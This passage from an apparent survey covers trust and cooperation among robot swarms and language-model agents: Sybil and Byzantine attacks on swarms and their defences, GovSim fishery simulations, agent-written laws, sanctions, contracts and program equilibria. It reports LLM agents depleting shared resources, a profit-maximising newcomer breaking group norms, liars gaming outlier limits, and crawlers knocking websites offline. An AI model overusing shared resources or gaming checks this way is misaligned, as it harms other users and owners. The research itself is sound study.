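| Varying its power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

In a delivery test with two real customers and six false ones, a helicopter that treated every customer as real flew an average of 41.8 metres. With the direction check it flew 12.1 metres, close to the 10.9 metres it would have flown if it had responded only to the real customers. In another test, two helicopters positioned themselves near their customers. The attack pushed them up to 3.77 metres from the best positions on average, and the check reduced this to 2 centimetres.

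These are good results, but they come from indoor tests with no more than ten real customers at a time. The error rates would be a bigger problem in a large service where attacks were rare. If 10 of 1,000 identities were false and the rates for a stationary attacker held, the check would catch nine or ten of them but also reject about 30 real customers, who would make up three quarters of all those rejected.

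The check can also fail to distinguish two honest robots that are in the same direction. In a chamber that absorbed reflections, the robots had to be about 3 degrees apart for the check to distinguish them. Ordinary rooms were easier because the reflections differed even when the direct paths lined up.

*On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) objects that radio noise makes this approach's guarantees only probabilistic, and claims that digital signatures can give absolute guarantees against an attacker who copies an existing robot's identity. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) argues that such methods need bulky sets of antennas, and proposes small reflecting tags instead. Gil and colleagues had tried to avoid the bulk by making the robot spin. Software agents have no location to measure, so they need some form of digital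 identity.

The direction check doesn't catch a robot that uses one name and lies about the temperature, but it makes trimming useful again, because an attacker who wants three votes needs three robots.

### Listening only after repeated checks

A single radio check can be wrong, so later work combines many checks. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, let each robot account for how confident it is that its neighbours are legitimate. They prove that, under what they call mild assumptions, a team can then withstand any number of malicious robots. The designer must choose between finishing quickly and coordinating almost as well as if there were no attack.

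Suppose an honest robot passes a check three times in four and a liar passes one time in four. A robot that trusted a neighbour after one pass would often make a mistake. If it required at least eight passes in ten independent checks, a liar would meet that standard only about once in 2,400 attempts. An honest robot would meet it only about half the time, so many honest robots would have to wait for more checks.

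Looking at the running score after every check creates another problem, because a liar needs to be lucky only once to pass. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical test designed for repeated looks, which limits the chance that a liar will ever pass, however long the robots keep checking. Each robot ignores a neighbour until the evidence shows that the neighbour's average score is above one half, and the check only has to be more accurate than chance.

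Kaminsky and colleagues tested this with five honest robots that had to agree on a direction of travel. Three malicious robots each used two extra names, giving them nine names to the honest robots' five. No trimming method can guarantee a sensible result when liars are in the majority. They compared their method with an older one on the same recordings of 35 trials, using a limit of 5%.

| | New method | Older method |
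|---|---|---|
| Times a robot trusted a false identity, per trial | 0 | 70.3 |
| Trials that ended in a direction outside the honest robots' range | 0 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Checks per connection before every robot was classified correctly | 40.3 | 24.2 |

The older method learned to exclude the liars, but only after their messages had misled the team. The new method is slower at the start because honest robots also ignore one another. This delay is acceptable for robots choosing a direction, but could be dangerous for two vehicles about to collide.

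In a second test, three robots built a shared map by exchanging neural networks, and an attacker replaced one robot's messages with a network trained on an altered scene. Trimming helps little here because nobody can tell which of a network's numbers is too high. With the new method, the finished map differed from one made without an attack by about 2 centimetres on average.

The method assumes that the set of compromised connections never changes. Kaminsky and colleagues acknowledge the still unsolved problem of an attacker who behaves well for the first 50 checks and then takes over a trusted connection.

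### Making false reports expensive

All these radio checks examine the sender. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a system that instead checks the content of each report and takes tokens from a robot if its report is too far from the others'. The robots drove at random over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the percentage that was white, which was 25%.

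The robots kept their accounts on a blockchain, a shared logbook of which every robot holds a copy and which no single robot can alter. A program stored in the logbook, known as a smart contract, applied the rules:

1. A robot stakes 40 tokens each time it submits an estimate.
2. When the contract has as many estimates as there are robots, it compares each one with the team's current figure and rejects those that are too far away.
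3. It averages the accepted estimates to get a new team figure.
4. Robots with accepted estimates get their 40 tokens back and share the stakes of those whose estimates it rejected.

If 16 robots each submit an estimate with 40 tokens and the contract rejects three of the estimates, the robots that sent those three lose their tokens. The other 13 get their 40 tokens back and split the lost 120, which gives them about 9 more each.

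Every robot also receives a basic income of 20 tokens, so that it can afford to start. The contract pays it at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where each block is a new page of the logbook. New blocks appear at least 15 seconds apart, so ten hours allow at most 2,400 blocks and 12 payments. A robot whose estimates are always rejected can therefore afford to submit only six in that time. This works even if the robots don't want tokens, because a robot without them can't submit anything.

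Strobel and colleagues ran the system on 24 real robots, of which 0, 3, 6 or 9 were Byzantine and always reported 0% white. With no Byzantine robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points. With nine, it stayed below 2.2 points, whereas a plain average would have been about 9 points too low. The team took longer to agree when there were more Byzantine robots. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below 3 points.

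Some honest robots also lost out, because the contract punishes error as well as dishonesty. In one long simulation, two of them sent poor early estimates because they had seen only a few tiles. They lost their stakes and earned much less than the other honest robots from then on.

Published figures for how far is "too far" disagree. The 2023 paper puts the limit at 20 percentage points. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 10, although all three researchers behind the 2023 paper also worked on this one. The smaller limit fits the results better. With six liars among 24 robots, the first average would be about 19%, so a limit of 20 points would have let the false reports of 0% through.

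### Liars that know the limit

A lying robot can read the contract and keep its estimates just inside the limit. Zakir and colleagues simulated robots that always reported about 9 percentage points below the team's current figure. If a quarter of the estimates came from such robots, the team would settle on about 22% instead of 25%, and the contract would pay the liars as if they were honest.

The token system also fails if the liars are there from the start. In a simulation where half the initial robots were Byzantine, those robots pulled the team's figure towards 0. The contract then rejected honest robots that joined later as outliers, and the team never recovered.

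Zakir and colleagues therefore let the robots vote on whom to expel. Each robot lists its suspects by a method that the others can't see, and the contract removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. A new robot can't vote until it has contributed a set number of valid estimates.

The researchers tested this by sending Byzantine robots into a healthy team of 12, with two more arriving each time the team expelled one. When newcomers could vote after a single valid estimate, the liars voted out the honest robots and took over. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates, the liars made up as much as 80% of the team at one point, but most of them could not yet vote. In the last 15 minutes, when the researchers sent in no more liars, the liars' share fell below a third. The team also expelled some honest robots, especially when the liars were subtle.

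The robots in this system decide who belongs to the team, but they can't change the rules for deciding. The designers set the length of the vote, the share of lists needed and the waiting period for newcomers. Zakir and colleagues suggest that robots could one day vote on these settings too, with a larger majority and a delay that would let a human supervisor stop a bad change.

### When there is no fact to check

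All these methods depend on something that more than one robot can observe, such as the colour of the tiles or the direction of a radio signal, so a false report tends to stand out. Robots can't check each other's preferences this way. If five robots with different owners report how high they would like to fly, and the answers are 10, 11, 12, 11 and 100 metres, the last answer may be honest. Trimming would discard it anyway, and a token system would fine the robot's owner for wanting something unusual.

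The methods also do not test whether the team's purpose is good. A swarm that counts white tiles accurately could use the same contract to count people at a demonstration, and the checks would work equally well no matter who wanted the count. Strobel and colleagues define a Byzantine robot as one whose actual behaviour differs from its intended behaviour. If the people who run the swarm intend harm, a robot that refuses to take part fits that definition, and the others would take away its tokens or vote it out.

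## Language-model agents sharing a fishery

Robots that disagree about how much of a floor is white can go back and check, but agents that draw on a shared supply can use it up even if they all report honestly. Researchers now study this problem with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because these agents can discuss it with one another in plain English. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), which several later studies build on.

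### A year on the lake

In GovSim's main scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. All five run on the same language model. They get identical instructions, which explain how the lake works without encouraging them to be greedy or generous. Each month has three stages:

1. Each agent privately chooses how much to catch. The simulation carries out all the choices at once, then shows everyone what each agent took.
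2. The agents talk. They can suggest quotas, complain or make promises, but nothing they say is binding.
3. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tonnes.

If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, it collapses and nobody can fish again. A run ends after 12 months at most.

If each agent catches 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake refills to 100. If each catches 12, only 40 remain and the lake refills to 80.

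| Month | Stock if each agent takes 10 tonnes | Stock if each agent takes 12 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 |

In the third month the five agents plan to catch 60 tonnes of fish in total, but only 40 tonnes remain. If they take all of it, each will have caught 32 tonnes in three months, whereas taking 10 tonnes a month would have given each agent 120 tonnes over the year.

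Suppose instead that the agents have settled on 10 tonnes each, and one of them takes 20 for a single month. The lake refills only to 80. For it to return to 100, the five agents can take only 30 tonnes the next month, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tonnes instead of 20, and each of the others catches 16 instead of 20. This is a social dilemma because the greedy agent gains 6 tonnes while the group as a whole loses 10.

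Agents can also deplete the lake while keeping their agreements. If all five go back to catching 10 tonnes each when the stock is 80, it falls to 60 and then to 20, which is less than the 50 tonnes they would catch next. The safe total catch is half the current stock, so a fixed quota of 10 tonnes each is safe only while the lake is full.

### How the models of 2024 did

Piatti and colleagues used the same equations for two other scenarios, shepherds sharing a pasture and factory owners polluting a river. They ran each of the three scenarios five times with each model, for 15 runs per model.

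| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |

An average catch of 20 means the agents took everything in the first month. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never got through a year. The best three completed eight, seven and six of their 15 runs. These results are too close to rank the three with confidence.

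These figures are now history, because later models are far more capable. But the same result can have several causes, and a more capable model does not remove all of them. Agents can empty a lake for three reasons:

- They fail to calculate. Each agent believes that 12 tonnes is safe.
- They fail to agree. Each agent knows that the total must stay at 50, but the group never settles who gets how much.
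- They fail to comply. The group agrees on 10 tonnes each, and somebody takes 20.

A survival rate doesn't show which of these happened, so an experimenter has to remove one obstacle and see whether the fish last longer.

### Failure to calculate

Piatti and colleagues argue that communities failed mainly because most models could not work out how their catches would affect the group over time. Models that were better at forming beliefs about other agents kept their communities going longer, with a correlation of 0.83. Survival times improved significantly when the researchers prompted each agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it was about to. This prompt is close to the Kantian test that Loke proposed for robots in public spaces.

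Better arithmetic may not explain all of the improvement from the prompt. An agent that considers what would happen if everyone took 12 tonnes has to work out the group's total, but it may also become less willing to take more than its share.

An experiment with electricity instead of fish helps distinguish short-sightedness from selfishness. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model act as households that produce spare electricity by day and need it at night. Each could store energy in its own battery, cut some of its demand, or add to or draw on a shared reserve. The reserve refilled by itself, fastest when about half full. The researchers told the agents to keep their own power on. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

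All three models tested (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) preserved the reserve as long as demand was no higher than the fastest rate at which it could refill. When demand was about 20% above that rate, all three overdrew the reserve. Between rounds 5 and 7, the average reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest, so the agents were reducing their own later supply.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also computed what selfish but far-sighted households would do under the same rules. The reserve would last if each household valued the next round at 95% of the present one, so selfish goals did not make the shortage inevitable. The language models drained the reserve as much less patient households would. Because the comparison covers only reserve levels, it doesn't show whether the agents misjudged the effect of their requests or understood it and gave it little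 weight.

### Talking and electing a leader

The households had no way to reach an agreement, but the agents in GovSim can talk to each other. Piatti and colleagues also ran GovSim without the conversations and found that communication reduced overuse of the resource by 21%. About 62% of what the agents said was negotiation.

People benefit from talking too. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested this in laboratory experiments, published in 1992 as *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Their volunteers drew on a shared resource and earned money from what they took. Groups that could talk earned considerably more than groups that could not, although their promises were not binding. Talk should have made little difference, by the reasoning of the second pavement game. Ostrom is better known for her studies of real fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, where she found that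 communities can make their own lasting rules without a government or a private owner taking over.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to a GovSim fishery with eight agents and up to six rounds. Four agents were candidates with set characters, based on the social value angles that Rus's group used for drivers. Before each catch, the candidates published their policies and the other four agents voted. The winner led the discussion but could not force anyone to obey.

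Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. The GPT-4o results, with agents told to be truthful, show where the benefit came from.

| Type of leadership | Total catch | Runs that lasted all six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 0% |
| Elected | 179 | 63% |
| Fixed leader who cares about the group | 221 | 90% |
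| Fixed leader who wants to beat the group | 101 | 0% |

A considerate permanent leader did better than an elected one. Elections did keep out bad leaders, since competitive candidates often got no votes. But catches were less equal, and so less fair, under elected leaders than under the considerate permanent one.

The groups with elections differed from the leaderless groups in more than having a leader. The leaderless groups contained only neutral agents, whereas every group with an election included at least one candidate who cared about the others' catches. The leader also received the true catch figures, which nobody else could see, and wrote a report on them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from considerate members or better information rather than from the vote.

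### Laws that the agents write themselves

An elected leader on this lake can only persuade the other agents, but in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents pass laws that the software enforces. After each catch, the five agents discuss what to do, and any of them can propose a law written as a short computer program. The software tests each proposal on a copy of the lake and shows the agents a summary of its effects before they vote. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round. It can cap catches, impose penalties, move fish between accounts, or expel a member.

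Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, so the five need 35. An agent that runs short and has no savings starves and drops out for good. Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral in three versions of the lake, with 40 pairs of runs in each. Survival in the table means the group reached round 12 and nobody starved.

| Supply | Sustainable catch per round by the end | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
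|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely enough | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Being able to make laws raised group survival by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but gave no advantage when the lake could not feed everyone. Even the first result is uncertain, because its p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.211 after correction for six such comparisons. A group counted as surviving if nobody starved, even if it had expelled some members.

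Once a catch limit becomes law, an agent cannot exceed it, much as an Amazon robot cannot make a move that its map does not contain. Failures under the harshest conditions must therefore have causes other than agents breaking the limit. A lake that yields 28 units can feed four agents. The group could expel one agent early, or save fish while they were plentiful and share them later. The agents proposed both kinds of law but voted down most of the expulsions. Across all three versions of the lake, laws that capped catches passed 35.4% of the time. Laws whose summary named somebody for expulsion made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of them passed.

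Some of these proposals were badly designed as well as unpopular. Of the 118 proposals on the poorest lake that named the agents to be removed, 91 would have removed two or more, often including the proposer. Only one of the 91 passed.

Rehm also put a fixed expulsion law to thousands of separate votes, changing one sentence in the instructions each time. Explaining the shortage of fish made little difference to how agents voted on expelling a peer, which suggests that a failure to calculate was not the main reason for voting no. Telling agents what to value strongly affected whether they accepted their own expulsion. On the poorest lake, 91% accepted it when told they had a duty to the community, compared with 34% when no sentence was added and 2.5% when told to pursue their own interest.

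How the ballot presented the law mattered as much. In another test, a law passed 8.3% of the time if the summary showed who would be expelled immediately, and 54.7% of the time if the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis, so the summary named nobody. Two thirds of the voters who saw only the summary of the delayed law mentioned the expulsion in their explanations, so most of them had noticed it. Whoever designs the ballot therefore has considerable power over what the agents decide, although the agents write all the laws in Rehm's experiment.

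Letting the models reason at length before they acted also raised survival on the poorest lake, from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all 11 groups that survived had expelled somebody. Survival rose by the same amount when the agents were instead given a treasury of 100 units, which they could distribute by law. If they kept the lake full, the shortage would be 7 units a round, so the treasury could cover it for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. Ten of the 40 groups kept all five members fed this way. Most of the others collapsed while the treasury still held enough to save everyone.

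Rehm also tried giving one agent the power to enact laws without a vote. Every expulsion law then took effect, but survival rose to only 15%, which was not a statistically significant increase. The single ruler enacted fewer laws per run than the majority had, so the test does not settle whether removing the vote helps.

### Punishing an agent that overfishes

In the original GovSim, no law stops an agent from taking more than it promised. The group has only a norm, a rule of behaviour that its members expect of one another. Piatti and colleagues tested how robust such norms are by letting four agents based on GPT-4o fish together for three months, then adding a newcomer. The newcomer had not seen the earlier discussions and was instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others.

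The share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others talked to it. This experiment comes closest to isolating non-compliance, because the established group had already had a chance to find a working arrangement, but the newcomer had never agreed to the rule it broke.

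Ostrom, Walker and Gardner let some of their volunteers fine one another. Fines alone helped much less than discussion did, partly because people had to pay to impose them and sometimes punished the wrong person. Groups did best when they talked first and then chose their own system of fines to back up what they had agreed.

Language models have not shown the same benefit so far. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 models with freely downloadable weights on a simpler commons game. Ten agents in two groups of five share a pool of 100 tokens, and each may take up to 10. The experimenters triple whatever is left and divide it equally among the agents. Each agent ends up with 30 tokens if nobody takes any, but only 10 if everyone takes 10. An agent that takes one more token gains 1 and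 loses 0.3 from its share of the tripled remainder, so the selfish choice is to take the full 10.

The agents don't have to forecast regrowth, yet only 0.5% of the play came close to the best result for the group. In a second version, an agent could spend a token to take 2 tokens from another agent in its group. Kumar and colleagues cite experiments in which such sanctions cut people's extraction by 30 to 60%. Sanctions didn't improve the models' results. On a scale where 0 is the best result for the group and 1 is the selfish equilibrium, the game with sanctions was about 0.05 closer to 1.

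Enforcement is difficult partly because agents must spend their own tokens to punish others. Taking 10 tokens instead of none earns an agent 7, so the others must spend 4 tokens on sanctions to make it a loss. If the threat of another fine then makes the offender leave its 10 tokens in the pool for one round, each of the others gains 3. An agent that spent all 4 tokens itself would still lose 1, whereas four agents that spent 1 each would all gain 2. Each would rather leave the punishing to somebody else, so enforcement is a second social dilemma. Agents in this game also can't sanction the other group, which draws on the same pool.

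### How a pointless rule can help

Agents may also have to learn how to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied this with programs that learn from scratch by trial and error. Eight of them gather berries, which come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous. An agent that eats a poisonous berry gets only 1 point for each berry it eats once 100 steps have passed. This delay makes it very hard for the agent to tell which berry was to blame.

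In one version of the game, the poisonous berry is taboo. When an agent eats one, the others see it change colour and can fire a punishing beam at it. The agent that fires loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target has broken the taboo, the agent that fired also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. An agent that breaks the taboo loses points on average if the chance of punishment is above 4 in 35, or about 11%, so agents can learn to avoid the berry without learning that it is poisonous.

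A third version added a taboo on a harmless berry. The agents then learned to enforce and obey the rules faster, spent less time poisoned, and were less likely to relapse into punishing the innocent, even though the added rule prevented no direct harm and each correct punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points. Without any taboo, they never learned to avoid the poison.

The useless rule gave them more practice because they saw more violations, and the skill of spotting and hitting an offender was the same for both berries. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had made a related argument with a formal model, in which groups with more "silly rules" do better, as long as those rules impose no burden, because members get more chances to see whether their group still enforces its rules. On a lake, a required order for announcing catches would not protect the fish, but it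 would quickly show whether anyone objects when an agent breaks a rule.

The extra taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of learning. The researchers supplied the rules and rewarded agents for punishing correctly, which removed the second dilemma that Kumar and colleagues left in place. Language models are trained on text about rules and punishment before they join a group, so they may need less practice than agents that learn from scratch.

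### Why larger groups do worse

Five agents can discuss a quota, but hundreds of AI assistants that share an online service may never communicate. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents. Consulting a model for every move would be slow and expensive at that scale, so they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe each strategy once and then turn it into a program. In half the requests they asked for a strategy that served the group, and in the other half for one that served the agent itself.

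In the study's commons game, an agent extracts either lightly or heavily, and heavy extraction doubles its catch for that round. Under the study's regrowth formula, one heavy user in an otherwise careful group of 4 leaves the next round's stock at 84% of its full level, compared with 99% in a group of 64. The heavy user gains the same amount that round in either group, but bears far less of the damage in the larger one.

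The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of higher earners. A score of 0% is the lowest total reward possible in the game, and 100% is the highest.

| Size of group | Users with a group-minded assistant at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 91% |
| 64 | 19% | 15% |

Small groups sometimes consist entirely of group-minded agents, which then do well and attract imitators. If half of all users are group-minded, this happens in about one in 16 random groups of 4, but in only about one in 18 billion billion groups of 64. Also, some selfish strategies were mild. Gemini's selfish strategies did well in groups of 4, and 41% of users in the small-group simulation ended up with them.

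Groups can fail even without greed. When all 64 members used strategies that Gemini had written to serve the group, they scored only about 50%. The agents had no conflicting goals, so the fault must lie in the strategies' calculations or in how the strategies responded to one another. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies did well in groups of every size.

The test was harsh because the agents were anonymous, had only two possible moves and could not talk to each other. The results also depended on how strongly users favoured higher earners, but larger groups were riskier throughout.

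### From simulated fish to real servers

AI programs already compete for shared resources. Willis and colleagues cite web crawlers that collected training data so aggressively from small code-hosting websites that they knocked some of them offline. This could have happened without any operator intending it. Unlike the agents on the lake, crawlers belong to rival companies that don't meet every month and may not know how much the others are taking. The websites' owners and users bear most of the harm but have no say in how the crawlers are run.

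GovSim's standard groups, like those in the energy experiment, also consist of copies of a single model. Copies may agree on a quota more easily than agents from different companies would, or they may all make the same mistake. The newer studies don't include the most capable models available in autumn 2026 either, so their failure rates don't show how those models would behave.

A more basic problem is that the results depend on the instructions. Changing one sentence moved the result from 2.5% to 91%, so a simulation can't reveal a model's fixed willingness to make sacrifices, if it has one. It can show how a given model behaves under given instructions. For deployed agents, the principals write those instructions, and a company whose agent does better when told to look after itself has a reason to give that instruction. A fishery simulation with neutral prompts leaves out this pressure,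 which the imitation experiment is meant to represent.

Models have also very probably read about the problem they are asked to solve. Books and articles have discussed overfished lakes and overgrazed pastures for decades, and an agent that recognises the story may repeat its moral without working anything out. GovSim offers a partial check, since its three scenarios use the same equations. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons is about a pasture, so if recognition were enough, the shepherds should have done at least as well as the fishers, but they did worse. Piatti and colleagues suggest that sheep and grass are harder to keep track of than fish alone. A better test would use the same equations in a story that does not appear in any textbook.

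Kumar and colleagues tested whether good behaviour in a game carries over to real work. They had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget, then compared the results with the same models' play in six games. Models that drew more from the common pool in a game about team production wrote less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports, even after the researchers allowed for differences in general ability.

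Behaviour in the commons game was less consistently related to the reports that models wrote. Models that took more from the pool tended to write reports that were less accurate but scored higher for quality, and both relationships were reversed in the version with sanctions. Such reversals can arise when a statistical model estimates the separate contributions of two strongly correlated measures. Kumar and colleagues describe all these links as associations, not causes. A company could use such games to decide which models to test further, but it would still have to test how those models spend the shared budget they will be given.

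## Contracts and other binding agreements between AI agents

On the simulated lake, an agent that promised to catch 10 tonnes could still take 20 unless the group had passed a law against it. Agents with different owners rarely share a legislature, but two of them can make binding agreements. They can agree on a penalty payment for breaking a promise, let a third party decide for them, or read each other's code before acting.

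### How a fine changes the pavement game

In the game where two delivery robots meet at a tight gap, each can give way or push on. Their companies could sign a contract under which a robot that pushes on pays the other 2.5 points. If both push on, the payments cancel out.

| | B gives way | B pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| A pushes on | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If B gives way, A gets 3 by giving way too and 2.5 by pushing on, which is the old 5 minus the fine. If B pushes on, A gets 2.5 by giving way, because it collects the fine, and 1 by pushing on. Giving way is now best for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both give way and neither pays the fine.

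The fine has to be above 2, because a robot gains 2 by pushing past one that gives way. With a fine of 1.5, a robot would still do better by pushing past one that gives way (3.5 against 3), but it would also do better by giving way to one that pushes on (1.5 against 1). The companies would then disagree again about which robot should wait.

Both companies have a selfish reason to sign, since each gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it. The contract works even if the robots don't care about each other and, unlike retaliation, even if they never meet again.

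### Contracts for agents that learn

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) turned this idea into a general method for programs that learn by trial and error. In its model, a contract states what each agent pays or receives for every combination of actions in every situation. The payments add up to zero, and there can be a further payment on signing. One agent proposes the contract, and it takes effect only if every agent accepts. The agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes what they earn from it.

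In Cleanup, one of the test games, apples grow only while a nearby river is clean. Agents earn points for eating apples and nothing for removing waste, so selfish agents leave the river dirty. No agent would promise to clean for nothing, but one might accept a contract that gives it points for each piece of waste it removes. Letting agents give each other points is not enough, because nothing commits the giver in advance.

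The main theorem is that selfish agents with a wide enough choice of contracts will reach the highest possible total reward. More exactly, this happens in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is an equilibrium where each agent's plan is still its best choice in any situation that might arise. That condition excludes threats an agent would not want to carry out. The proof builds a suitable contract:

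1. The proposer finds the joint plan with the highest total reward.
2. The contract fines any agent that departs from the plan as much as it could earn in the whole game. If an agent can earn at most 5 points a round and each round counts nine tenths as much as the one before, the fine is 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50.
3. A payment on signing leaves every other agent exactly as well off as it would be without a contract.

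The proposer's reward is therefore

highest possible total − what the others would get without a contract

In the pavement example, this is 6 − 1 = 5. The other robot pays 2 to sign, gets 3 from the game and ends with 1, the same as it would have had without the contract. The group's total is as high as it can be, but one agent keeps the whole gain. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that this hardly matters in a robot fleet that only has to coordinate, but is clearly unfair elsewhere. A designer could cap the payments, though that might lower the total.

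The theorem also assumes that every agent can see the full state of the game and that only one agent proposes contracts. If two agents can propose them, the theorem may not hold, because an agent can use its own contract to steer the game towards a situation where it will have more bargaining power.

In the experiments, groups of two, four and eight agents played five games. With contracts, groups of every size reached the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. The game Cleanup was harder with four or eight agents, because they had to learn which contracts to propose while still learning how to behave under them. So the researchers first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then let them propose and accept contracts themselves. Trained this way, agents with contracts at least matched a single central controller in nearly all the more complex games. They sometimes did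 better than the controller, probably because it has to learn over every combination of moves at once.

In another game, an ambulance is stuck behind cars approaching a merge. For each time step of delay, the ambulance loses 100 points and a car loses 1. The ambulance can offer the cars points for hanging back. Vehicles that looked after only themselves did much better with these offers than without them.

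In all five games, however, the researchers wrote the contract themselves and left the agents to agree on one number. In Cleanup, this was a payment between 0 and 0.2 per piece of waste. The agents did not have to work out what the contract should be about, which is a large part of the problem.

### Letting a mediator choose

A mediator is a third party that agents can ask to act on their behalf. Its plan is public, and no agent has to use the mediator. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give navigation apps as an everyday example, since drivers who follow one let it choose their route.

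In the pavement example, a good mediator would have both robots give way if both delegate to it, and have a robot that delegates alone push on. The table shows A's score.

| | B delegates | B gives way | B pushes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| A gives way | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A pushes on | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than either of the other choices, and it is better than both if B delegates too. It requires no payments, which helps when the agents have no common currency. But both companies have to trust the mediator to follow its published plan. If A is sure that B will push on, A gains nothing by delegating, so both robots pushing on is still an equilibrium.

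### Programs that read each other's code

Software can show a rival exactly how it will decide, which people can't do. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units of good and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean their streets, each counts 30,000 units, and if both give to fight global warming, each counts 40,000. If only one cleans its streets, it counts 50,000 and the other counts 20,000.

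Now suppose that AI systems run both funds, and that donors insist on seeing the source code. Each fund submits a program, and each program can read the other before it chooses. Game theorists call a stable pair of such programs a program equilibrium. The simplest cooperative one uses this program on both sides:

```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
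```

If both funds submit it, both cooperate. If one submits anything else, the other fund defects and the one that switched gets at most 30,000 instead of 40,000, so neither gains by switching. Versions of this idea go back to the 1980s, and Tennenholtz, who had earlier worked on social laws for robots, analysed it in 2004.

However, the test compares text, so an extra space or a renamed variable prevents cooperation between two programs that would behave identically. The two funds would probably need different code in any case, because they support different towns.

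A more robust program would base its choice on what the other program does instead of what its code looks like. It could run the other program and copy its choice, but if the other does the same, each waits for the other to finish and neither ever decides. Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that stops, after about 100 steps on average, when one of them cooperates outright. Every earlier program in the chain then copies that choice. In the pavement example, a robot that always pushed on would score only about 1.04 against this program, instead of the 3 it could get by cooperating. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will.

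All these schemes require companies to publish their code and prove that their machines run it. They are also harder to apply to a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like a short program.

### Which mechanisms work for language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with two other ways of sustaining cooperation: repeated play with the same partner, and reputation, where partners change every round but each agent can see its new partner's record. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told every model to maximise its own points and matched the models against one another in all combinations.

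Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma and a small Traveler's Dilemma, like the one about service quality. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally. A player therefore gets back only half a point for each point they put in. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest another $4 in the other's business, while the other decides whether to share the returns.

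For contracts and mediators, each agent first wrote a proposal, and the agents then voted. They played under the winning proposal if they accepted it. In the table, a score of 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects, and 1 is the average if everyone cooperates. The scores for single games are calculated from the study's average payoffs.

| Mechanism | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust |
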